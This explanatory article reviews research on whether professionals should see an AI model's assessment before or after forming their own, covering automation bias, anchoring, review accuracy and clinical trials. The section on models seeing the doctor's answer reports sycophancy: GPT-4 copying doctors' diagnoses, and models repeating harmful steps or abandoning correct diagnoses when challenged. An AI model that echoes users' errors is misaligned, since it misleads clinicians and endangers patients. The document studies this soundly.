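# AI First Assessments Before Professional Review

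## What a first assessment by a model is and what it does to the review

A first assessment is a diagnosis, score, recommendation, ranking or summary that software produces before the professional responsible for a case has judged it. Hospitals, courts, child-protection agencies and immigration offices use such assessments. Some of the software uses language models, some calculates statistical scores from past records, and some applies fixed rules written by people. A person usually still signs the decision, and lawmakers tend to treat that signature as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. Whether the signature protects against those mistakes depends on what the person does with the software's answer, which depends partly on when they see it.

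In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 40 X-rays of dogs' chests and abdomens to 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-healthcare company Mars. The radiologists had to say which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. A tool built from neural networks had already estimated the likelihood of each finding.

Eleven of the radiologists worked AI-first, meaning that they saw the model's assessment before forming their own view. Each X-ray opened with the model's percentages on the screen and a red triangle beside every finding it put at 60% or higher. A radiologist could start with the triangles, look for each marked abnormality in the image and answer yes or no. The other eight worked human-first, meaning that they recorded a view before seeing the model's. They went through the findings on the same X-rays without percentages or triangles, entered provisional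 answers, and only then clicked a button to see the model's estimates. They could still change any answer before moving on to the next dog.

These are different jobs. The AI-first radiologist checks claims, and a finding without a triangle gets whatever attention is left over. The human-first radiologist searches the whole picture, commits to an answer, and afterwards has a list of disagreements to settle, each of which means reopening a judgment already made. People seldom reopen them. The eight human-first radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which Fogliato and colleagues put at about 5% of the cases where radiologist and tool had disagreed. (Other researchers write "concurrent" for AI-first and "sequential" for human-first.)

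### The forms a first assessment takes

The X-ray tool gave its assessment as both a score and a recommendation. The score was a percentage, and the radiologist had to decide how high was high enough. The recommendation was a triangle, which appeared when the score reached a threshold already set at 60%. The triangle made a considerable difference, even though radiologists could also see the percentage. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings that the tool scored between 55% and 59%, and 48% of those that it scored between 60% and 65%. A few points of likelihood can hardly explain a jump of that size. The 60% threshold came from an earlier use of the tool, in which it helped radiologists label images for training.

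A summary can influence a decision without containing a verdict, because it selects which facts the professional sees. Software condenses a long file, such as a medical history or a bundle of witness statements, and the professional decides from the condensed version. A mistaken score may look odd to someone who knows the case, but nothing in a summary shows that a fact has been left out. The only way to find the omission is to read the full file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

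A filter removes cases from the reviewer's queue. Chief Talent Officer, a publication for human-resources executives, gives a hypothetical example from hiring. A vacancy draws 600 applicants. Screening software ranks them, marks 450 as weak matches and removes those from the hiring manager's list. The manager reads the remaining 150 applications, interviews eight people and makes an offer. The manager makes the final choice, but nobody has read the applications of three quarters of the applicants. Suppose that one removal in ten was a mistake. That makes 45 suitable applicants whom the manager cannot recover, however carefully he or she reads the other applications. The manager is also unlikely to notice if the software consistently misreads military service, or a career gap spent caring for a relative, because the applications that would show the error have been removed.

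Employers don't necessarily choose this arrangement. In Chief Talent Officer's account, a tool starts by summarising résumés and then begins to rank them. Someone sets a cut-off because the volume is overwhelming, and later the cut-off starts to trigger rejection emails. Each step is a configuration change, and by the end the software's output takes effect unless somebody steps in. The article cites a 2022 survey by SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, in which 64% of respondents said that their tools automatically filtered out unqualified applicants. Among organisations with such tools, 19% said that they had overlooked or excluded qualified people. That figure can reflect only mistakes that organisations discovered. Applications rejected by a filter get a review only if somebody deliberately searches the rejected pool or reads a random sample of it.

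### Automation bias, anchoring and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for what happens next comes from research on pilots and control-room operators, who worked with automated warnings and advice long before caseworkers did. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) separates misuse of automation, which is over-reliance that leads to lapses in monitoring or to biased decisions, from disuse, which is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments. In their account, complacency sets in when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones draw attention away from the automated one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, so that its errors pass into the decision. A pilot who overlooks a failing engine because no warning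 light came on makes an error of omission, while one who shuts down a healthy engine because a light did come on makes an error of commission. Similarly, a radiologist might leave a fracture out of the report because no triangle marked it, or report a fracture that isn't there because a triangle marked the spot.

The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and neither did working in a team. These findings may apply less to a judge alone with one file, because much of the research concerned people monitoring machinery while busy with other tasks. A caseworker with forty files and a daily target is closer to the people studied, since competition for attention is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation.

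Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or opinion to influence a later judgment, even when the person making the judgment doesn't trust the source. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration in law, by Englich and colleagues in 2006, in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards random numbers. In one experiment, the number was the total of two dice they had thrown themselves. They had no reason to trust the dice as a guide to sentencing, so a reviewer who distrusts the software and checks its work can still end up closer to its number than the evidence warrants.

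The position of the anchor seems to matter. A preprint, *Bias by Necessity* (2026), reports an experiment in which participants read background material and then estimated a quantity, with an anchor placed either before the material or after it. The measure was how far the estimate had moved from the anchor, as a fraction of the distance from the anchor to the truth, so that 0 means the participant repeated the anchor. Participants who met the anchor first averaged 0.51, and those who read the material first averaged 0.68. (The effect size that the preprint states, 0.52, does not fit its own means and standard deviations, which imply nearly 0.8. The direction deserves more confidence than the magnitude.)

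Having reviewers answer before they see the model's assessment does not eliminate anchoring, because their own first answer is also an anchor. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate alone and another with the software's advice. On average, the assisted estimates were about halfway between the experts' first estimates and the software's. Under time pressure, the weight on the software's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the experts' first estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

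Reliance is a person's behaviour in adopting or rejecting advice, while trust is an attitude. A caseworker may distrust a tool and still follow it because there is no time to do anything else. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The same person can do both. Either is hard to detect in an individual case because an observer needs to know what the person would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for the model's wrong one. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is starting with a wrong answer and keeping it despite correct advice. If the person and the model agreed from the start, the outcome doesn't show whether the person relied on the model.

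Experiments find that people both fail to use correct AI advice and follow wrong advice, at rates that vary considerably with the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which examined a set of 122 low-confidence questions separately, participants adopted the model's suggestion on those questions 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

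This literature does not closely match the workplaces it is supposed to inform. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and 20 collected the participant's own answer before showing the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the software is used. An institution that works AI-first has no record of what its staff would have thought, so it lacks the evidence that most of these studies use to identify over-reliance.

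### Accuracy after review

Schoeffer and colleagues also set out the bookkeeping that connects reliance to results. A final decision can be right because the model was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, or because the model was wrong and the reviewer put it right. Let *a* be the model's accuracy. Let *h* be the false override rate, the share of the model's correct answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones, and *c* the correction rate, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer puts right. Then:

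accuracy after review = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Suppose that the model is right 90% of the time (a = 0.90), and that the reviewer changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones (h = 0.05) and corrects 40% of its errors (c = 0.40). Accuracy after review is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895, slightly worse than the model's 0.90 without review. Out of 1,000 files, the model gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer then makes 45 of the 900 wrong and corrects only 40 of the 100.

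The review improves on the model only if its gains, (1 − a)c, exceed its losses, ah. Dividing by (1 − a) gives the condition c > ah/(1 − a). With a = 0.90, the correction rate must be more than nine times the false override rate (c > 9h). The reviewer above needed to catch over 45% of the errors but caught 40%. The required ratio of c to h rises quickly as models become more accurate.

| Model's accuracy (a) | Condition for review to help | Correction rate needed when h = 0.05 |
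|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | c > 2.3h | above 0.12 |
| 0.80 | c > 4h | above 0.20 |
| 0.90 | c > 9h | above 0.45 |
| 0.95 | c > 19h | above 0.95 |
| 0.99 | c > 99h | impossible |

If a model is right 99% of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error lowers overall accuracy if they spoil a little over 1% of the correct answers. When more than two answers are possible, a reviewer who catches an error must also find the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion arrived at the right answer only 28.9% of the time. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are. A reviewer who removes 40 grave errors but introduces 45 trivial ones may be well worth having.

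The review's value depends on whether the reviewer can tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer without this ability cannot, on average, beat a model that is better than chance. If such a reviewer overrides a 90%-accurate model on a random tenth of the files, accuracy falls to 82%.

A poor reviewer and a superb one might both agree with the model 90% of the time. The agreement rate is the easiest figure for an institution to collect because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but for the same reason it can't distinguish good review from no review. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no files wrong, and three reviewers each disagree with it on 100 files. If a reviewer's disagreements fall exactly on the model's errors, the final accuracy is 100%. If they fall at random, it is 82% on average, and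 if they all fall on correct answers, it is 80%. Someone who approves everything without opening a file has an agreement rate of 100% and an accuracy of 90%, which is higher than the accuracy of two of the three reviewers.

Agreement can also be high because most cases are easy or have nothing to find. The AI-first radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment matched the tool on 91% of findings, but the tool had flagged only 11% of them, so most matches were findings that both left unticked. On the flagged findings, the radiologists agreed with the tool 71% of the time. Final accuracy is also an ambiguous test of the reviewer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes that the same gain can come from sharper discrimination or merely from adopting correct advice more often. Measuring *h* and *c* separately requires giving reviewers cases with known answers, including some that the model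 got wrong.

### The case for going AI-first, and the case against

The worked example compares the reviewed decision with the model alone. Those who favour showing the model's answer first usually compare it with the professional alone, because that is the practical alternative in most offices. If the professional would be right 80% of the time, then 89.5% is a large improvement, and it matters little that the model alone would have been right 90% of the time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives this argument some support. A default judgment is a ruling against a party who has failed to respond, and the reviewers had to check whether each case met a list of requirements. Reviewers with the AI assistant generally did better than both reviewers without it and the assistant alone. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they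 gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.

The other familiar argument for showing the AI's assessment first is speed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), summarising earlier experiments, reports that people who see the recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident. The X-ray experiment did not find a difference in speed. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image, though individual times varied so widely that a study of 19 people could easily have missed a modest difference. Readers in the AI-first group did agree with each other more, scoring 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several readers on which 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for the human-first group. Greater consistency benefits patients and litigants because the outcome depends less on who reviews the case. Supporters expect a first assessment to help tired or inexperienced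 reviewers most, by preventing some of their very poor decisions. They also argue that advice has little effect on experts when it arrives late, and the 70 revisions in 10,560 answers are good evidence for this.

Opponents answer that consistency is valuable only when the model is right, since reviewers who rely on the same tool will also repeat its mistakes. On the findings that radiologists dispute least, the AI-first group was slightly more accurate than the human-first group when the tool was correct (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%), although with so few participants the second gap could be chance. Opponents also question the confidence that reviewers gain from AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice lowered the share of questions on which participants suspended judgment by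 about 16 percentage points and made them surer of their answers, even when the advice was wrong. Raising the stakes did not reliably restore their doubt. This is a serious loss for professionals who should ask for more evidence when a file contains too little, and accuracy figures may not reflect it.

A further objection is that review may get worse over months of use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues from his own experiments that systems which give direct answers make people reliant on them, and that this reliance later makes people less able to detect even obvious errors. He adds that with time pressure and productivity targets, human oversight risks becoming "procedural theater". The article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how fast error detection would decline. If he is right, *c* falls with use, and a review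 that passed its test in the first month may fail it in the twelfth.

The usual remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they see the model's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested several ways of doing this, called cognitive forcing functions. One was the human-first order, and another withheld the recommendation until the participant asked for it. They reduced over-reliance, but participants tended to do worse when the model was wrong under the designs they trusted and preferred, and better under those they found mentally demanding. An institution that chooses its workflow by staff preference may therefore pick the one in which staff catch the fewest mistakes.

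## Doctors who see the model's diagnosis before or after forming their own

At the end of 2023, 50 American physicians each spent an hour on written cases that were hard to diagnose. All had their usual reference sources, and half also had GPT-4, the language model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse with the model to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

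These doctors had access to a model that scored 16 points higher than the control group, but they gained almost nothing from it. Perhaps they wrote poor prompts, anchored on their own first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The trial also let doctors consult the chatbot at any point in a case, so it could not show whether it mattered if they did so before or after forming their own diagnosis.

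### One set of cases, two orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues kept the same cases and scoring scheme and varied whether doctors saw the model's diagnosis before or after forming their own. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they enrolled 70 US-licensed physicians: 39 residents, who are still in specialist training, and 31 attendings, who have finished it. Nearly all worked in internal medicine. The six vignettes described real patients, with their history, examination and laboratory results. They were unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Each doctor completed as many as possible in an hour.

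The software was GPT-4 with a long system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and no retraining. The instructions were to list five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps, and to compare the model's analysis with the doctor's in a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis and the evidence for and against it.

The 27 doctors in the AI-first arm pasted the vignette into the system, read its diagnoses and next steps, asked questions if they wished, and then wrote their own answers. They could also ask for the comparison table. The 43 doctors in the human-first arm began with conventional resources, such as Google or the clinical reference UpToDate, and wrote a complete set of answers. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system. The system returned its analysis and the comparison table, and the doctors had to revise or confirm their answers.

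Two physicians graded each case without knowing who or what had written it. The 19 points broke down as follows:

- three possible diagnoses, 1 point each (3 points)
- the findings that support each diagnosis and the findings that oppose it, up to 2 points for each set (12 points)
- the final diagnosis, with 2 points for the best answer and 1 for a plausible or insufficiently specific one (2 points)
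- the next steps (2 points)

Everett and colleagues call the last four points "clinically actionable" because they cover what the doctor concludes and does. The other 15 are for the reasoning. A doctor could score 79% with a wrong final diagnosis and useless next steps, so a score of 85% does not mean that 85% of the patients got the right diagnosis.

### The scores, and what each one compares

| Condition | Mean score | Cases |
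|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | 146 |
| Human-first | 82% | 146 |
| AI-first | 85% | 108 |
| The GPT-4 system alone | 87% | 30 |

Both workflows beat conventional resources, AI-first by 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and human-first by 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6). AI-first scored an estimated 3.0 points higher than human-first, but the interval runs from a 1.7-point advantage for human-first to a 7.6-point advantage for AI-first, which is larger than human-first's entire estimated gain over conventional resources.

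The 75% is the score of the human-first doctors' own first answers, not of a separate control group, so the 6.8-point gain compares the same doctors before and after they used the model. Part of that gain could come from simply going over a case again, and the trial had no group that did this without the model.

The AI alone scored 87% according to the results but 90% according to the abstract. The discussion reports a median of 89.5%, so the abstract probably rounds that median and lists it beside three means. Everett and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, also gives both 87% and 90%. With either figure, the trial found no statistically significant difference between the assisted doctors and the AI alone.

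AI-first had a clearer advantage on the four actionable points, where its doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point per case. On the 15 reasoning points, the arms differed by less than half a percentage point. The actionable score matters most to a patient, but it was a secondary outcome, and the researchers compared it with a t-test on individual cases. Unlike their main analysis, this test doesn't account for several cases coming from the same doctor, so it can make a difference look more certain than it is.

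AI-first doctors averaged 631 seconds per case and human-first doctors averaged 688, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Six human-first doctors deviated from the instructions. Excluding their cases raised the human-first average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant, but the researchers decided on that analysis afterwards, and it removes doctors from only one group.

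Some doctors' answers also got worse after they read the model's analysis. In the human-first arm, the actionable score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8% of the total. Eleven of the falls were by one point and the other was by two. (Another 83 cases did not change, which makes 147, one more than the arm contained.) The AI-first arm has no comparable figure because nobody knows what those doctors would have written alone, so the lack of recorded declines there is not evidence that the model did less harm.

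One AI-first doctor did notice that the system had wrongly listed a fever, and replied that the vignette didn't include one. The patient felt feverish but had a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F.

### When the model has already seen the doctor's answer

The facilitator noticed that the model's analysis in the human-first transcripts often resembled the doctor's, even though the system prompt told the model to analyse the case independently before considering anything the doctor had written.

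Everett and colleagues checked this after the trial in 58 cases, 29 from each arm, all from two of the six vignettes. In 14 of the 29 human-first cases (48%), the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. To estimate how often this would happen by coincidence, the researchers compared human-first doctors' answers with AI-first outputs for the same vignettes, produced without the model seeing any doctor's answers. Complete overlap occurred in 1 of 29 of these comparisons (3%). For next steps, complete overlap was 52% in the human-first cases and 24% in the comparisons. The sample was small and the check was unplanned, but such a wide gap on the diagnoses is unlikely to be due to chance.

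A second opinion is useful because it can disagree, which also makes its agreement evidence that the first opinion is right. Suppose a doctor's leading diagnosis is right in 70 cases out of 100. A model that sees only the case, and not the doctor's diagnosis, agrees with 80% of the right diagnoses and 10% of the wrong ones, or 56 right and 3 wrong. When the two agree, the diagnosis is right 95% of the time. If the model instead repeats the doctor's diagnosis in half of all cases and assesses the rest from the case alone, it agrees with 63 right diagnoses and 16.5 wrong ones, so a diagnosis they agree on is right only 79% of the time. It also disagrees with half as many of the doctor's mistakes, 13.5 instead of 27. The only difference the doctor sees is that the second model seems to confirm his or her judgment more often.

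The trial's figures give no such breakdown. The model listed five diagnoses and the doctor three, so even when the model repeated all of the doctor's, it still added two of its own. One of those two might be correct, but a doctor who sees all three of their own diagnoses at the top of an apparently independent list has less reason to read the rest.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They first ran simulations on the trial's data with GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 8.3% of simulations when it received only the case, and in 79.4% after it received the clinician's reasoning. The researchers then gave 61 published case records from the New England Journal of Medicine to 21 configurations of eight models.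 In some runs, the model also received notes from a fictional clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. With these notes, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often than without them. The average drop across all 21 configurations was 5.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting showed no drop.

The fictional clinician also proposed harmful next steps, which physicians had graded by how badly they could hurt a patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps in the worst category, which could lead to death. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. The effect is therefore much weaker in several newer models than in the one Everett and colleagues used, but it is still present.

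A model that resists a doctor's mistakes may also resist corrections. Lopez and colleagues also had the clinician argue with the model. GPT-4o switched to the right diagnosis every time the clinician argued for it, but it also switched from the right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering gave up a right diagnosis in only 6% to 7% of cases, but they accepted a correct one in only 26% to 28%. For models that very readily adopt the clinician's view, Lopez and colleagues advise doctors to get the model's list of diagnoses before entering their own. Starting the clinician's notes with "I am not confident in my reasoning" also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried it on.

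This complicates the usual argument for human-first, which is that the doctor's judgment stays independent. It does, but in Everett and colleagues' version the model's analysis leaned towards what the doctor already thought. The two arms therefore differed in the quality of the advice as well as its timing, and the worse advice given to human-first doctors may explain part of the 8.9-point gap. If so, that is a fault of this particular workflow, and software could correct it without showing doctors the model's answer first.

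### The radiologists and the later trials

In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, this could not happen, because the X-ray tool calculated its percentages from the image alone. Even there, AI-first radiologists were only slightly more accurate overall than human-first ones (91% against 90%). The tool's accuracy was 94%. The AI-first group reported 71% of the findings that the tool flagged, and the human-first group reported 65%. The difference came mainly from findings that the lead radiologist had classed as non-critical (76% against 65%). It was much smaller for critical findings, which need immediate care (67% against 65%). Radiologists may have looked harder for themselves when a mistake would have been dangerous. That would be reassuring, but the comparison between critical and non-critical findings was an unplanned analysis of 19 people.

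After seeing the software's answer, the human-first radiologists almost never revised their own, while the human-first physicians' actionable scores changed in well over 40% of cases. The physicians may also have made edits that didn't affect the score. The comparison is rough because each physician case had many answers and each X-ray finding had a single yes or no. The radiologists also saw only a percentage and a triangle, without reasons, whereas the physicians read a written argument for and against each diagnosis and had to confirm or revise. The radiologists found late advice a nuisance, and those in the human-first group called the tool useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. At least 96% of the physicians in each arm enjoyed working with the system.

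*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) supports the idea that a written argument moves people who have already committed themselves. Physicians answered questions unaided and then again with a language model. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they gave up roughly a third of those correct answers. Citations made a large difference. With a supporting citation, the adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, and resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. Answering first did not protect these doctors from a wrong answer that came with a reference. (Trials that plant errors in the advice test this more directly.)

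A later study comparing the two orders found the opposite of one of the radiology results. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, used 82 published reports of difficult hormonal and metabolic disorders. Their system, PULSE, combines a medically trained language model with a search of the research literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reconsidered them with PULSE's output. Another three junior specialists and three residents had the output beside the case from the start. Accuracy was similar, ranging from 48% to 56% among the doctors who went first and from 45% to 62% among the others. But the doctors who went first ended up closer to PULSE. Only one of the two, the doctor or PULSE, was right in 6% to 15% of their cases, compared with 12% to 37% for doctors who had the output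 from the start.

One explanation is that the human-first doctors returned to each case specifically to review PULSE's answer, whereas doctors who saw everything on one screen could skim it. Another is that the groups were tiny and contained different people with different levels of training. The study still undercuts any general rule that people who commit to a diagnosis first will end up further from the software's answer.

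Evidence from patients in ordinary care is scarcer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes 102,059 virtual primary-care visits in which clinicians could see a list of diagnoses from an AI system. They chose a diagnosis on the list in 84.2% of visits, and the top-ranked one in 60.9%. These figures measure how often clinicians agreed with the AI and, according to the review, should not be read as accuracy.

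### Does the trial favour either order?

Everett and colleagues call their trial exploratory, with good reason. They randomized whole sessions of up to five doctors, which left the arms different in size (27 and 43 doctors) and in hospital mix. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston supplied 56% of the AI-first doctors and 35% of the human-first ones. The main analysis adjusted for individual doctors and cases, but not for hospitals or sessions.

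The researchers planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference between the workflows. Human-first doctors scored 82%, so an advantage that large would have put AI-first doctors at 92%, above the model working alone. A smaller effect was more likely, but the trial had little chance of detecting one, so its finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule it out.

The vignettes probably made the software look better than it would in practice. Somebody had already interviewed and examined the patient, ordered the tests and written up the relevant results, and much of a real diagnosis depends on doing those things well. The participants were also volunteers, and 91% said beforehand that they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning. A doctor who dislikes the software might benefit less from it, whether they see its diagnosis before or after forming their own.

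Everett and colleagues attribute the gain over conventional resources to their tailored system, because plain GPT-4 had given the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial no clear benefit on the same cases. The model alone scored about the same in both trials, which supports this explanation. But the trials recruited different groups of doctors a year apart, and about two thirds of Everett and colleagues' participants already used generative AI at least monthly, compared with 42% in the earlier trial. Tailoring may help, but it is evidently not always necessary, because plain GPT-4 has helped doctors with a different task. Another trial by Goh's group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, randomized 92 physicians deciding how to manage patients in five cases. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with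 GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

Unlike those two trials, *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) fixed the order. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor with chest pain, answered questions about risk and treatment, and then reconsidered their answers after reading GPT-4's advice. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

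GPT-4 is now several generations old. The physician experiment added in a later revision of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used GPT-5.4 in April 2026, but it compared doctors with and without AI and did not vary the order. If a newer model is more accurate, anchoring on it does doctors less harm. If it also copies the doctor less, as several models did in Lopez and colleagues' simulations, having the doctor go first loses its main disadvantage. Everett and colleagues' 3-point difference is therefore a poor guide to how well either order would work with such a model.

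### Separate judgments, then a comparison

In a third design, the doctor and the model each judge the case before either sees the other's answer. The doctor writes a diagnosis and next steps, and the system locks them. A separate session of the model receives the case file but nothing the doctor has written. The screen then shows both answers with the differences marked, and the doctor makes the final decision. The system keeps both original answers on record.

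Everett and colleagues wanted the model's assessment to be independent of the doctor's, so they instructed the model to disregard the doctor's answers. But a language model generates its answer from all the text it receives, including passages it is told to disregard. Leaving the doctor's answers out of the first request would have kept the model's assessment independent. A few human-first participants broke the trial's rules by pasting in only the vignette, and so unintentionally got an independent second opinion.

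Keeping the model's diagnosis independent of the doctors' is harder in a hospital than it was in the trial. The trial's vignettes contained history and test results, but a real patient's record usually also includes the referring doctor's suspicion and the treating doctor's working diagnosis. To keep these opinions from the model, a hospital would have to decide which notes to withhold, and some of those notes also contain facts needed for the diagnosis.

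Separate judgment also takes as much of the doctor's time as human-first does, and it leaves doctors anchored on their own answers. The evidence on anchoring is mixed. Both Fogliato and colleagues' human-first radiologists and Huang and colleagues' junior specialists had independent tools, but the radiologists seldom revised anything, while the junior specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses. If the doctor and the model compare answers in conversation, a conformist model may abandon a correct answer as soon as the doctor objects, which is a good reason to keep its original answer on the screen.

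In return, the institution gets a record of the doctor's unaided judgment, which AI-first lacks, and an independent judgment from the software to compare it with. In Everett and colleagues' human-first arm, doctors made their judgments unaided, but their answers influenced the model's. None of these trials randomized doctors between a second opinion from a model that had been given their answer and one from a model that had not. That comparison would show how much of the AI-first advantage came from the order and how much from the model copying the doctor.

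## What trained doctors do when the model's suggestion is wrong

The GPT-4 system in Everett and colleagues' trial gave mostly good advice, so the trial shows little about how doctors handle a model's mistakes. Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences tested this directly by planting mistakes in the advice. They report the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

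A trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available for all of them. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and left all six unmodified for the other half. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

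Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The group given unmodified advice averaged 84.9% on a score covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the next steps, while the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of the first group's cases and 76.1% of the second's. After statistical adjustment, the gaps reported in the preprint were 14.0 points for the score (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6).

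These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If this group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, its overall average of 76.1% means that it got the leading diagnosis right in only 61.7% of the flawed ones, a fall of nearly 29 points. That assumption may not quite hold, because a doctor who notices an error in one case might reject good advice in the next. Some of the loss would then come from too much suspicion.

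### Why it matters that doctors could ignore the advice

The physicians also had conventional resources, and reading ChatGPT's recommendations was optional. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

These doctors could avoid the advice entirely, and their training had warned them about it, so its influence is harder to blame on the design than in an experiment that shows everyone the advice. The comparison also includes doctors who never looked at the advice and so could not have been misled. If 70% of the group read the flawed recommendations, a 29-point fall across the whole group implies a fall of about 41 points among those who read them. This is a rough calculation from a small trial, but it shows why optional advice can do more damage than the group average suggests. In practice, doctors may also be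 most likely to ask a chatbot about hard cases, where they are least able to spot a bad answer.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measured how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than with right advice. It did not include doctors working without ChatGPT, and some doctors who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have missed the right one anyway. All the doctors had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial did not test whether the course helped. It may have, but it didn't make doctors reliable at catching errors that the researchers considered catchable.

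### A traffic light beside the diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Both groups received the errors this time, but only one group also received a warning.

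The top of the warning panel showed doctors how accurately ChatGPT had performed on standard medical test sets. Below that, each recommendation had a percentage and a coloured light, both based on the average of confidence ratings the researchers collected from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Under the rules registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets, orange if it was at least that high but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard caution.

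Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets is 85%. If two models rate a recommendation at 95% and the third at 50%, the average is 80% and the light is red. If the third model rates it at 70%, the average is just under 87% and the light is orange. A single model can therefore trigger the red light, but only if its rating is far lower than the others.

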